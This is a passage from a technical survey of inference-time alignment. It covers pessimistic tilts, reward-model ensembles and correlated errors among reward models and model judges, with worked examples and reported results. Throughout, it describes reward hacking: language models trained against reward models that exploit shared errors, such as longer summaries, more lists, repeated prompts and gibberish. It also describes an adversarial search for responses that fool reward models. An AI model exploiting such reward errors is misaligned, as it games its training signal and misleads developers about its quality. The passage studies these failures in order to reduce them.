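Pessimism can also fail on problems that are easy to learn. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, every response is either good or bad, and the reference model gives a good one with probability at least γ. The learner sees which responses were good for past prompts, then must pick a good one from k new candidates. At γ = 10%, 47 candidates are enough to include a good one 99% of the time, so the difficulty is choosing one.

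Whether this is learnable depends on the set of possible reward functions. The set "shatters" d pairs of responses, each pair belonging to some prompt, if for every way of marking one winner per pair, some reward function in the set labels all the winners good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the set shatters some d pairs. The paper proves that learning is possible if and only if this dimension is finite. Its method learns to compare two responses, then runs a tournament among the candidates.

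Now suppose that the responses to each prompt have a known order of quality, and a response is good if it lies above a cutoff that varies unpredictably between prompts. A lower-ranked response is never good when a higher-ranked one is bad, so there is no pair in which either response could be the only good one. The alignment dimension is therefore zero, and the learner needs no training data. It returns the highest-ranked candidate, which is good whenever any candidate is.

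The per-response minimum can't do this. However many other prompts the learner has seen, the cutoff for a new prompt could lie above two candidates, so both score 0 and the tilt falls back on the reference model. The minimum discards the order of the candidates, which the reward functions agree on. A learner that took the minimum of the difference between the two rewards would find that the higher candidate is never worse and sometimes better.

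The positive theorems don't contradict this. Their coverage number is infinite for a prompt that never occurs in the data, so they give no guarantee for the pessimistic tilt in that case, even though a different method succeeds.

### When the bonus does not bound the error

All the guarantees for a penalized tilt assume that Γ(y) is at least the true error on every response. Zhao and colleagues prove this by assuming that the true reward is among the candidate functions, that the learner finds the best-fitting candidate, and that D(y) can be calculated for the whole set. All of this is feasible for linear rewards. For neural networks, they refer to heuristic approximations of D(y), which the proof doesn't cover.

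The guarantee fails if the bonus is too small on even one rare response. If H's bonus were 0.2 instead of 4.4, its score would be 0.8 and the tilt would still return it 22% of the time. Good average calibration doesn't rule out this kind of error. A bonus that is too large loosens the guarantee. Doubling a valid bonus raises the bound on the shortfall from 4β E_p*[Γ²] to 9β E_p*[Γ²].

The guarantee still holds in a weaker form if the error exceeds the bonus by at most δ₀ on every response. In that case ĝ − δ₀ is a valid lower bound, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the tilt. The same proofs limit the shortfall to 4β E_p*[(Γ + δ₀)²], and also to 2E_p*[Γ + δ₀]. As ratings accumulate and Γ shrinks to zero, the bound falls to the smaller of 4βδ₀² and 2δ₀. With δ₀ = 0.05 and β = 20, it never drops below 0.1, however many ratings the developer collects.

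For a neural reward model, δ₀ is the worst excess error over all possible responses, including ones no rater would ever see, and it could be as large as the whole range of rewards. More ratings don't help if the raters misjudge a type of response, and an ensemble's spread doesn't reflect mistakes that all its members share. Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that handling reward models that cannot represent the true reward is an open problem.

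## When reward models make the same mistakes

An ensemble can guard against an error only if at least one member does not make it. The members usually learn from the same preference data and start from similar pretrained networks, so they often overrate the same responses. When they do, their scores agree, and a penalty on disagreement hardly lowers the scores of those responses.

### What disagreement leaves out

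Write the score that member i gives to response y as

r_i(y) = r(y) + c(y) + d_i(y),

where r(y) is the true reward, c(y) is the common error that all members share, and d_i(y) is the individual error of member i. The ensemble's mean is r(y) + c(y) plus the average individual error. Subtracting this mean from a member's score cancels both the true reward and the common error. The standard deviation σ(y) therefore depends only on the individual errors, however large the common error is. The minimum doesn't remove the common error either, because it equals r(y) + c(y) plus the lowest individual error.

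Suppose that, across the possible responses to a prompt, each member's error has variance 1 and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The common error then has variance ρ, and each individual error has variance 1 − ρ. For K members, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive

variance of the mean's error = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

average of σ² = (1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K.

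Adding members shrinks (1 − ρ)/K towards zero but leaves ρ unchanged. At ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance of the mean's error from 1 to 0.6, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.5.

If the errors are Gaussian, the minimum of five members is on average 1.16√(1 − ρ) below their mean. The last column of the table shows the increase in true reward under best-of-n from replacing a single member with the mean of five, assuming the true rewards also have variance 1.

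| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the mean's error | Average gap between mean and minimum | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.16 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 2% |

As the correlation ρ between the reward models' errors rises from 0 to 0.9, the error of their mean more than doubles, while the gap between the mean and the minimum shrinks by two thirds. Taking the minimum therefore lowers the reward estimate least when the mean is least reliable.

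In this simple model, taking the minimum doesn't help even at ρ = 0. The minimum falls below the mean by the same average amount for every response, so this gap cancels in the tilt. The minimum is also a noisier estimate, with an error standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 0.45 for the mean. A penalty can help only if the individual errors are larger on some responses than on others, and the overrated responses are among those with larger errors.

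Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can recover the common error from the scores alone. If a function h(y) averages zero over the responses to a prompt, adding it to the true reward and subtracting it from the common error leaves every score the same. Five scores near 4 fit a true reward of 4 with no common error as well as they fit a true reward of −2 with a common error of 6. To tell these apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements or a task with checkable answers.

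For Gaussian errors, they show that the true reward of best-of-n's pick is on average at most 2√(2v log n) below that of the best of the n candidates, where v is the variance of the ensemble mean's error. For n = 16 and ρ = 0.5, this bound is 4.7 with one member, 3.6 with five and 3.3 with infinitely many. It is loose, since the loss in their simulations never exceeded 12% of it, but like the variance, it does not fall to zero as members are added.

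### The worked example with a common error

In the worked example, the penalty succeeded because the overrated response D had a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the tilt by μ − λσ at β = 1 when five members agree about D, so its standard deviation is only 0.2.

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of D | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.79 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −1.03 |
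| no limit | 0.85 | −1.69 |

The penalty lowers B and C more than D, so the result gets worse as λ grows. Lowering β to 0.1 without a penalty keeps the expected true reward at about 0.50, the same as the reference model's.

A single member that doesn't share the error changes the result. If four members score D at 4 and the fifth scores it at −2, the mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 2.4, so μ − 2σ and the minimum are both −2, which is D's true reward. How well the minimum or a strong penalty works depends on how often all the members are wrong together. Afrin and Shihab note that the average correlation between pairs of members doesn't determine this, citing a 2026 result by Josef Chen about models that answer the same questions.

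### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The best evidence on shared errors in real reward models comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained 25 reward models for each task and size, differing only in their seeds. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, writing helpful replies in dialogues, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article.

Their figures for the largest Reddit models show how much of a reward gain depends on the seed. A random response from the reference model scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 responses scored 2.88 according to the model that chose it, 2.63 according to models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 according to models with other pretraining seeds. About a ninth of the apparent gain disappeared when the scoring model had a different finetuning seed, and about a quarter when it had a different pretraining seed. These scores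 can't show whether the remaining three quarters is real improvement or an error common to all 25 models.

To evaluate the steered responses, they trained a larger T5 reward model on the same preference data. The table shows how often this model scored the best of 64 Reddit summaries higher than an ordinary summary from the reference model. The penalized versions use λ = 1.

| Reward models | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
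|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, penalized mean | 70.3% | 81.6% | 87.2% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Pretrain ensemble, penalized mean | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 72.7% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

At the largest size, averaging over finetuning seeds raised the win rate by 2 percentage points over a single model, and varying the pretraining seed as well added another 2.7. Choosing a more cautious rule over the mean mattered less, raising the win rate by up to 1 point for the smallest models and lowering it by up to 1.7 points for the largest. Results for helpful replies were similar, with best-of-32 win rates of 81.6% for the mean of a pretrain ensemble, 80.5% for the mean of a finetune ensemble and 77.9% for a single model.

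The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared responses using PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. In PaLM 2's judgments, single models were again significantly worse than ensembles. Pretrain ensembles did better than finetune ensembles on Reddit summaries, but the two did not differ significantly on helpful replies. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's win rates showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's rewards did, as we would expect if the T5 judge shared some of the errors that the training exploited.

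Their reinforcement learning runs also help show whether a penalty does more than a lower β. They trained each version at five strengths, from β = 2 to β = 100. The next table gives the T5 judge's average reward for Reddit summaries at the strongest setting and at the best of the five.

| Reward models | 220 million, β = 100 | 220 million, best β | 770 million, best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −1.78 | −0.40 | 1.51 |
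| Finetune ensemble, mean | −1.31 | −0.39 | 1.66 |
| Finetune ensemble, penalized mean | −1.19 | −0.36 | 1.58 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | −0.82 | −0.34 | 2.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble, penalized mean | −0.96 | −0.25 | 2.02 |

For the smallest reward models, a single model at its best β (10) beat every ensemble at β = 100. With β tuned for each version, the penalty raised the pretrain ensemble's result by 0.09 at the smaller size and lowered it by 0.02 at the larger one. The pretrain ensemble's advantage at the larger size came almost entirely from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, and picking the best of five settings inflates every result a little, so the smallest differences may be noise.

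Afrin and Shihab also found little difference between the rules in a small test. They drew 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems from a model with 360 million parameters, then used five reward models and judges to select one answer per problem. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each picked a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems, and the plain mean did so for 10.0%, a difference of one problem. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. The test can't detect modest differences because the small model rarely produced a correct answer.

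### Five failures that every ensemble shared

Better win rates can hide a problem that all the reward models have in common. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the responses from reinforcement learning with the preference data and found five large changes that even pretrain ensembles did not prevent:

- About half of the helpful replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data.
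- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled in length.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries contained fewer numbers.

The Reddit failures began in the data, where raters slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more of the post. Every reward model learned these preferences, and training made the summaries far longer than any that raters had rewarded.

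The increase in lists is harder to explain, since lists were equally common among the preferred and the rejected replies. Training against the ensemble raised the share of lists to about 50%, as did training against three of its five members individually. In this analysis, Eisenstein and colleagues tracked only ensembles that average their members' scores. If the other two members scored lists lower, taking the minimum score instead might have limited the increase, but the analysis doesn't show whether they did.

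The news failures may come entirely from what the reward models are meant to measure, rather than from errors in measuring it. The models score only whether a summary is consistent with the article, and a short summary without figures makes few claims that could be inconsistent. Because this goal leaves out informativeness, five models that estimated it perfectly would all give high scores to the same unhelpful summaries.

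Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, a more negative view than that of Coste and colleagues, who used artificial labels from a gold model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result on problems with known answers, which need no gold model. In that paper, a language model was trained to earn good evaluations from other language models. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one. Later in training, though, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

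### How well disagreement predicts error

A year and a half before these ensemble experiments, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between ensemble members reveals a reward model's mistakes, with mostly negative results. The task was again to judge summaries. Each member started from the same pretrained language model but had its own randomly initialized output layer. For each member, they dropped a random half of the comparisons and counted the other half twice.

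The first experiment used the disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. At each step, it drew 16 random comparisons and picked the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most, until it had 4,096. If disagreement measured missing knowledge, these labels should have improved the reward model more than randomly chosen ones, but they did not. Two other ways of choosing comparisons also did no better than random choice.

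Either disagreement was a poor guide, or no choice of comparisons could have beaten random ones. To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they knew exactly how noisy each label was. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the size of the prediction error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They conclude that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the problem.

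σ can correlate with the mean's error only because some responses are harder to score than others. In the Gaussian model with equal variances, the two are independent, even if the members' individual errors are independent of each other. The increase from 3 to 42 members also fits the decomposition, because more members give a more precise estimate of the individual errors' variance. Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolation, that thousands of members might be enough. That would hold only if the common error is small or happens to be large on the same responses as the individual errors.

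Their explanation is that members finetuned from one pretrained model stay too similar. Finetuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, so they expect a trade-off between saving labels and estimating uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensembles support this explanation, but the five failures show that changing the pretraining seed alone doesn't make the members different enough.

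### Where common errors come from

Raters' habits are the most direct source of shared mistakes. Gleave and Irving describe an experiment in which Ziegler and co-authors collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that simply copied the article's opening sentences. Ziegler and co-authors attributed this to raters under time pressure, who preferred copied text because they could quickly see that it was accurate. Every reward model trained on those comparisons learns to favor copying, whatever its seed. Dropping a random half of the comparisons doesn't help, because the other half reflects the same habit.

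Pretraining also introduces errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared published reward models built on the Llama and Gemma language models and found systematic differences in the values they favor. It traced these differences to the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to text. To rule out the preference data as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of data, and the differences remained. The members of an ensemble built on one base model therefore share that model's biases. The pretrain ensembles in the T5 experiments have a similar limitation, because their members saw different samples of the same web text and used the same architecture and training recipe.

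Eisenstein and colleagues think shared pretraining also affected an earlier study by Anthropic researchers. That study trained two reward models on separate parts of the preference data, then used one for reinforcement learning and the other to score the results. As the model being trained moved away from its starting point, the second reward model's scores fell behind the first's. But both reward models were pretrained on the same data, so this gap may understate the real overoptimization.

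The ensemble's members may also extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves a language model's responses far from that data, where all the reward models can continue the same trend. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect Monte Carlo dropout has the same problem.

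Suppose each additional unit of length adds 0.5 to a response's true reward, up to two units above the average, and adds nothing after that. Raters compare responses that differ by one unit and never see one more than two units above the average. A reward model that is linear in length fits these comparisons perfectly with a slope of 0.5. For a response ten units above the average, it predicts a reward of 5, but the true reward is 1. Ensemble members trained with different seeds have slightly different slopes, so their predictions range from 4.9 to 5.1, but none of them predicts that the reward stops rising after two units.

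### The same weakness in a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian posterior has this weakness too if the model is misspecified, meaning that none of the reward functions it considers is the true one. In the length example, the Bayesian calculation from the linear head, with a prior variance of 1, gives a posterior over the slope. The table shows what happens to the ten-unit response as comparisons accumulate.

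| Comparisons | Estimated reward | Posterior standard deviation | μ − 2σ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 | 0.92 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 0.29 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 5.0 | 0.09 | 4.8 | 1 |

More data make the lower confidence bound worse. The posterior describes uncertainty about which slope fits best, assuming that some slope is right. Every slope with noticeable posterior probability makes the same mistake at ten units, so the spread between slopes doesn't reflect that mistake. Once more labels have determined the slope, the error is about 43 posterior standard deviations. A more flexible reward model could represent the plateau, but the comparisons still contain nothing beyond two units, so its score for the long response would depend mostly on the prior.

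*DEUP* (2021), which proposes predicting a model's errors directly, cites a general result from 2012 by Kleijn and van der Vaart. If a model is correctly specified, its posterior intervals eventually contain the truth as often as they should, but under misspecification they can contain it too often or too rarely. *DEUP* makes the same point about ensembles whose members all fail in a systematic way, since the spread among them does not include their shared bias. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) traces the problem to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about a network's parameters, which takes the network's form for granted.

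An ensemble can also mistake its own bias for noise in the data. *Position* (2025), which argues that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, describes an ensemble trained on synthetic data with almost no noise, whose predictions were systematically biased. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The paper adds that priors, dropout and random resampling of the data all introduce some bias. A reward model could fail in the same way. If it can't represent why raters prefer certain responses, it treats their choices as random, and a penalty on epistemic uncertainty doesn't increase.

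### How strongly errors are correlated

Recent measurements suggest that reward models share large errors, even when they come from different developers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. They found biases related to length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and overconfidence, even though earlier work had tried to remove all three. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to answer order.

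Most of the numerical estimates come from language-model judges, which are general language models prompted to compare responses. Researchers summarize a panel of K judges by its effective number, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance. This number approaches 1/ρ as K grows.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, treating the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by pairing each of five open models with two prompts, and also tested judges from the leading commercial developers. The table gives both papers' results, with Kohli's panel in the first two rows.

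| Judges | Test | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families | Sentence inference | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same nine models | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Ten judges from five open models | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three Gemini models | RewardBench | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on a sentence pair, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel did no better than its best single member, apart from a difference of 0.2 points on one dataset. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using a standard statistical model of their errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

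Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation. In Kohli's panel, it averaged 0.39 for judges from different families and about 0.44 for judges from the same family, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found 0.42 between commercial models from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models. Varying the training seed helped even less. Two judges that differed only in training seed had an error correlation between 0.36 and 0.39, and adding the second to a panel raised its effective number by 0.11. This is consistent with the weak results of finetune ensembles.

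More accurate judges can make more similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench pairs, but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average error correlation between commercial and open models was only 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, often chose the same wrong answer, and that accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

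These correlations don't carry over directly to reward ensembles because they describe right and wrong choices on fixed benchmark pairs, while steering selects unusual responses by design. Some of the correlation also comes from questions that are hard for all the judges, although Kohli found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. Hossain and colleagues show that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the measured average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. For a minimum over reward models, a weakness shared by a small group is less dangerous than a moderate error shared by all the models.

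Errors in the reference answers also inflate the measured correlation. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the stand-in for the truth has independent noise with variance τ², the measured variance of the common error rises by τ², while disagreement stays the same. This seems to matter little for benchmarks with reliable labels, since flipping up to 10% of the labels at random raised Hossain and colleagues' correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But when Afrin and Shihab scored responses with two held-out judges from different model families, the judges' rank correlation was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The size of the common error a developer measures on open-ended prompts can therefore depend on which model stands in for the truth.

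## Ways to reduce shared errors

Reducing shared errors requires changing whatever made the reward models alike, which may be their pretraining, their raters or how they extrapolate beyond the data. Most remedies address only one of these.

### Mixing model families and raters

Building an ensemble on several base models is meant to reduce the errors that reward models inherit from pretraining, but the available measurements suggest a small gain. In Kohli's panel of judges, the error correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within one. With these correlations, the mean of five judges has 51% of a single judge's error variance if they come from different families and 55% if they come from one. On benchmark pairs like these, mixing families therefore increases the error if the additional judges' error variance is more than about 8% higher.

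A developer with gold labels can also give less weight to members that err together. Wang and colleagues model the margin by which each member scores the correct answer above a wrong one as Gaussian, with mean vector m and covariance matrix S across members. The weights most likely to put the correct answer first are then proportional to S⁻¹m. Suppose three members each pick the correct answer 84.1% of the time, the first two have errors with a correlation of 0.9, and the third's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The third member then gets 1.9 times the weight of each of the others, and the weighted pool is right 92.4% of the time, compared with 91.5% for equal weights.

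They tried this in their grade-school maths test, which pooled four language models rather than reward models, and estimated m and S from 200 questions.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Equal weights | Weights that ignore correlations | Weights that use correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 55.5% | 47.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.0% | 57.2% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.6% | 76.5% | 76.2% |
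| Phi-3.5-mini | 84.3% | 83.8% | 83.7% |

Using the correlations to set the weights clearly helped only with Qwen2. With Gemma-3 it did worse than equal weights, because the covariance matrix was nearly singular and small errors in estimating it changed the weights a lot.

Training ensemble members on labels from different groups of raters can reduce shared errors that come from the raters' habits. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) suggest this in *WARM* as an extension of their method. It can help only with habits that differ between groups. If every group prefers longer summaries, every member will learn that preference.

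### Averaging the weights of reward models

Ramé and colleagues tested merging several reward models into one by averaging their weights, so that scoring a response takes one pass through one network. They finetuned the models from the same pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and sometimes the starting checkpoint. Averaging works here because networks finetuned from the same pretrained model usually remain accurate when their weights are averaged.

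Averaging the parameters of several reward models is meant to reduce errors that vary from run to run, such as memorized noisy labels. In a simplified two-layer model, if each training run learns a feature with probability p, averaging many members' scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging their parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². A feature that one run in five learns gets a weight of 0.2 when scores are averaged and 0.04 when parameters are averaged. A feature that every run learns gets a weight of 1 with either method. If every member rewards length, the merged model does too, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge.

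On Reddit summaries, a language model trained against the merged reward won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. Merging also did better than averaging two members' scores, the only ensemble tested. However, the language model that labelled the training pairs also judged these comparisons, so the test couldn't detect errors in the labels. Merging ten members instead of six delayed overoptimization without raising the peak, perhaps because the four extra members were less accurate. In a later comparison, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), weight averaging reduced the decline in win rate during training, but a method that reshapes the reward did better.

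The merged model gives a single score, so a pessimistic tilt has no disagreement to penalize unless the developer also runs the separate members. Merging also requires the members to share pretraining, which rules out mixing model families.

### Removing a known bias

If a developer already knows what the shared error is, one reward model is enough to correct it. A method called ODIN, which *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) includes among its baselines, trains a reward model with two output heads, one of which captures the preference for length. The developer discards that head before using the model. *HARVE* (2026) edits a finished reward model without retraining it. It finds the directions in the model's internal features that correspond to known hacks, and removes the part of the output layer's weight vector w that lies along them. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors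 spanning those directions, the new vector is

w − V Vᵀ w.

Removing a direction also removes any true quality it captures. In the earlier length example, extra length stops adding value after two units. Without the length term, the two-unit and ten-unit responses both score 0, although both are worth 1. The error on the ten-unit response falls from 4 to 1, but the error on the two-unit response rises from 0 to 1. The approach also only addresses hacks that someone has already listed.

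### Searching for responses that expose an error

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, find hacks automatically. They train a language model to write responses that get a high score from the target reward model R₁ and a low one from a second reward model R₂. Its training reward is

R₁(y) − k R₂(y), with k between 8 and 12,

as long as R₁(y) is above the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt, and a much lower value otherwise. They keep the responses with an unusually large gap between the two scores and pair each with an ordinary response, which they label as the better one. About 1,000 such pairs go into the preference data for a new reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

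The search found failures in three leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to text without punctuation. In checks of 50 samples per model, human judges confirmed that the adversarial response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. The remaining cases suggest that some automatic labels are wrong.

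With the new reward models, reinforcement learning on real preference data kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps. Their accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0% against 83.3%. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

The search cannot find an error that both reward models make. With k = 10 and standardized scores, the search's reward is 22 for a response that R₁ scores at 2 and R₂ at −2, but −18 for a response that both score at 2. Training therefore pushes the search away from shared errors, which Bukharin and colleagues list as a limitation. The choice of R₂ determines which errors the search can find. A second reward model that differs only in its seed exposes seed-specific errors, one from another family can also expose errors inherited from pretraining, and a check on the correct answer could expose errors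 that every reward model makes.

These attacks rarely worked on other reward models, with weak transfer for the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is some evidence that an ensemble of models from different families would catch such hacks, but the search kept only responses that a second model had scored low, which makes transfer less likely.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold reward. It was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so a penalty there would mostly add noise, and −0.70 on the adversarial responses. This favors penalizing only unusually large disagreements.

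### New labels on the steered model's responses

New labels can reveal a shared error if raters judge the responses that steering produces. Suppose one response in a thousand uses a trick that every ensemble member overrates by 6 points, and all responses are equally good. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference model contains about one with the trick. At β = 1, the tilt raises the trick's probability to 29%, so 1,000 steered responses contain about 290 with it. The reward models predict that these would beat ordinary responses 99.8% of the time, but raters would prefer them only half the time. The labels reveal this error however closely the ensemble members agree.

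The developer can add the new comparisons to the training data and refit the reward models. The next tilt may favor a different error, so the work takes several rounds. Ramé and colleagues note that this requires continued human annotation and computation. If the raters favor copied text or long answers, their new labels will reinforce the error. Labels avoid this problem where answers can be checked, as in maths or programming.

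Even accurate labels can fail to separate quality from a feature that accompanies it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a deliberately extreme case in *Alignment Tampering*. They finetuned a language model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. In a survey of human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

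Those rankings were reasonable, because the answers that mentioned AI were better. But a reward model trained on them scored the answer mentioning AI higher in 77% of pairs whose content was otherwise similar. GPT-4.1 itself preferred the answer without the word in 79% of similar pairs. Best-of-16 with this reward model raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues report that neither weight averaging nor repeated rounds of labelling removed the bias without lowering response quality. More comparisons between the model's own good and bad answers repeat the same pattern. To separate quality from the suspect feature, raters need pairs that differ only in that feature, like the comparisons that set length against detail in the earlier Bayesian example.

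In the same study, best-of-n amplified the bias even with outside reward models that had no preference for the word. A tilt only reweights what the reference model produces, so if the good answers all mention AI, selecting for quality also selects for the word. Correcting the reward's estimate of quality can't remove this effect, so the developer has to change the reference model or score the unwanted feature separately.

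### Distance from the training data

An uncertainty estimate based on distance targets shared extrapolation, because it grows away from the data even when all the reward models agree. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on estimates of this kind. A classical example is the Gaussian process, which assumes that responses close together in some feature space have similar rewards. Suppose the correlation between the rewards of two responses at distance d is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. If one response's reward is known exactly, the standard deviation of the other's is

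s √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)),

where s is the standard deviation before any data. This is 0.47s at a distance of ℓ/2 and 0.99s at 2ℓ.

In the length example, the linear model's posterior standard deviation for the ten-unit response fell to 0.09 after 50,000 comparisons. With ℓ = 2, the Gaussian process keeps its standard deviation at s, because more comparisons of short responses give no information about distant ones. Its estimated reward also returns to the prior mean of 0, so the response loses the 5 extrapolated points even before a penalty is applied.

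For this to work, the features must reflect how long the response is. The Bayesian linear head's uncertainty does increase with length, but it only doubles when every feature doubles, from 0.10 to 0.20 for the familiar response in the earlier example. That increase is too small to offset a large shared error.

The list-format failure is harder to detect because the preference data already contained lists. A reply with an ordinary list is close to many training responses, so a distance estimate does not flag it. Only the share of lists across all the replies was unusual. A novelty score trained on the reference model's output would miss the failure for the same reason if that output already contains lists.

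The KL term does penalize a shift toward lists. Training raised the share of replies with lists to 50%. If the reference model used lists in 8% of its replies, the same share as in the preference data, this increase requires a KL divergence of at least 0.61 nats. A limit of 0.1 nats would keep the share below about 23%, even if every reward model overrated lists.

A distance penalty, like the novelty penalty of Yu and colleagues, also lowers the scores of good responses that are unusual. If nine out of ten responses like D in the worked example were actually excellent, the penalty would make the tilt worse.

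### Setting the penalty and β together

A penalty and a lower β protect against different errors. Let f = μ − λσ be the penalized score and r the true reward. The earlier lower bound on the tilt's expected true reward becomes

(1/β) log E_p0[exp(β f(y))] − (1/β) log E_p0[exp(β(μ(y) − λσ(y) − r(y)))].

The second term measures the overestimates that remain after the penalty. A larger λ reduces these overestimates where the reward models disagree. When the models agree on a wrong score, σ is small, so lowering β is the only way to limit the damage without new evidence.

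In the worked example, the best setting depends on how common shared errors are. Suppose the reward models' scores for response D have a standard deviation of 2 on some prompts, while on the rest the models all overrate D by similar amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives the expected true reward, which is 0.50 for the reference model.

| λ | β | Models disagree about D | Models agree about D | Average, 10% agree | Average, 50% agree |
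|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | −0.79 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.81 | −2.00 | 1.43 | −0.10 |

If the error is shared on half of the prompts, the best β for λ = 2 is about 0.2, which only slightly beats the best unpenalized tilt. If it is shared on one prompt in ten, the average keeps improving as β grows, but the steered model then returns D almost every time on those prompts. A moderate β avoids this but gives a lower average than a large β. A developer can set this tradeoff by limiting how far the steered model may fall below the reference model on any group of prompts.

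To choose both numbers, the developer draws a set of responses to each calibration prompt from the reference model, scores them with the ensemble and collects gold labels once. Reweighting these responses, as described earlier, then gives an estimate of the average gold reward for any pair of settings. The derivative of the expected gold reward with respect to λ is

−β Cov(gold reward, σ),

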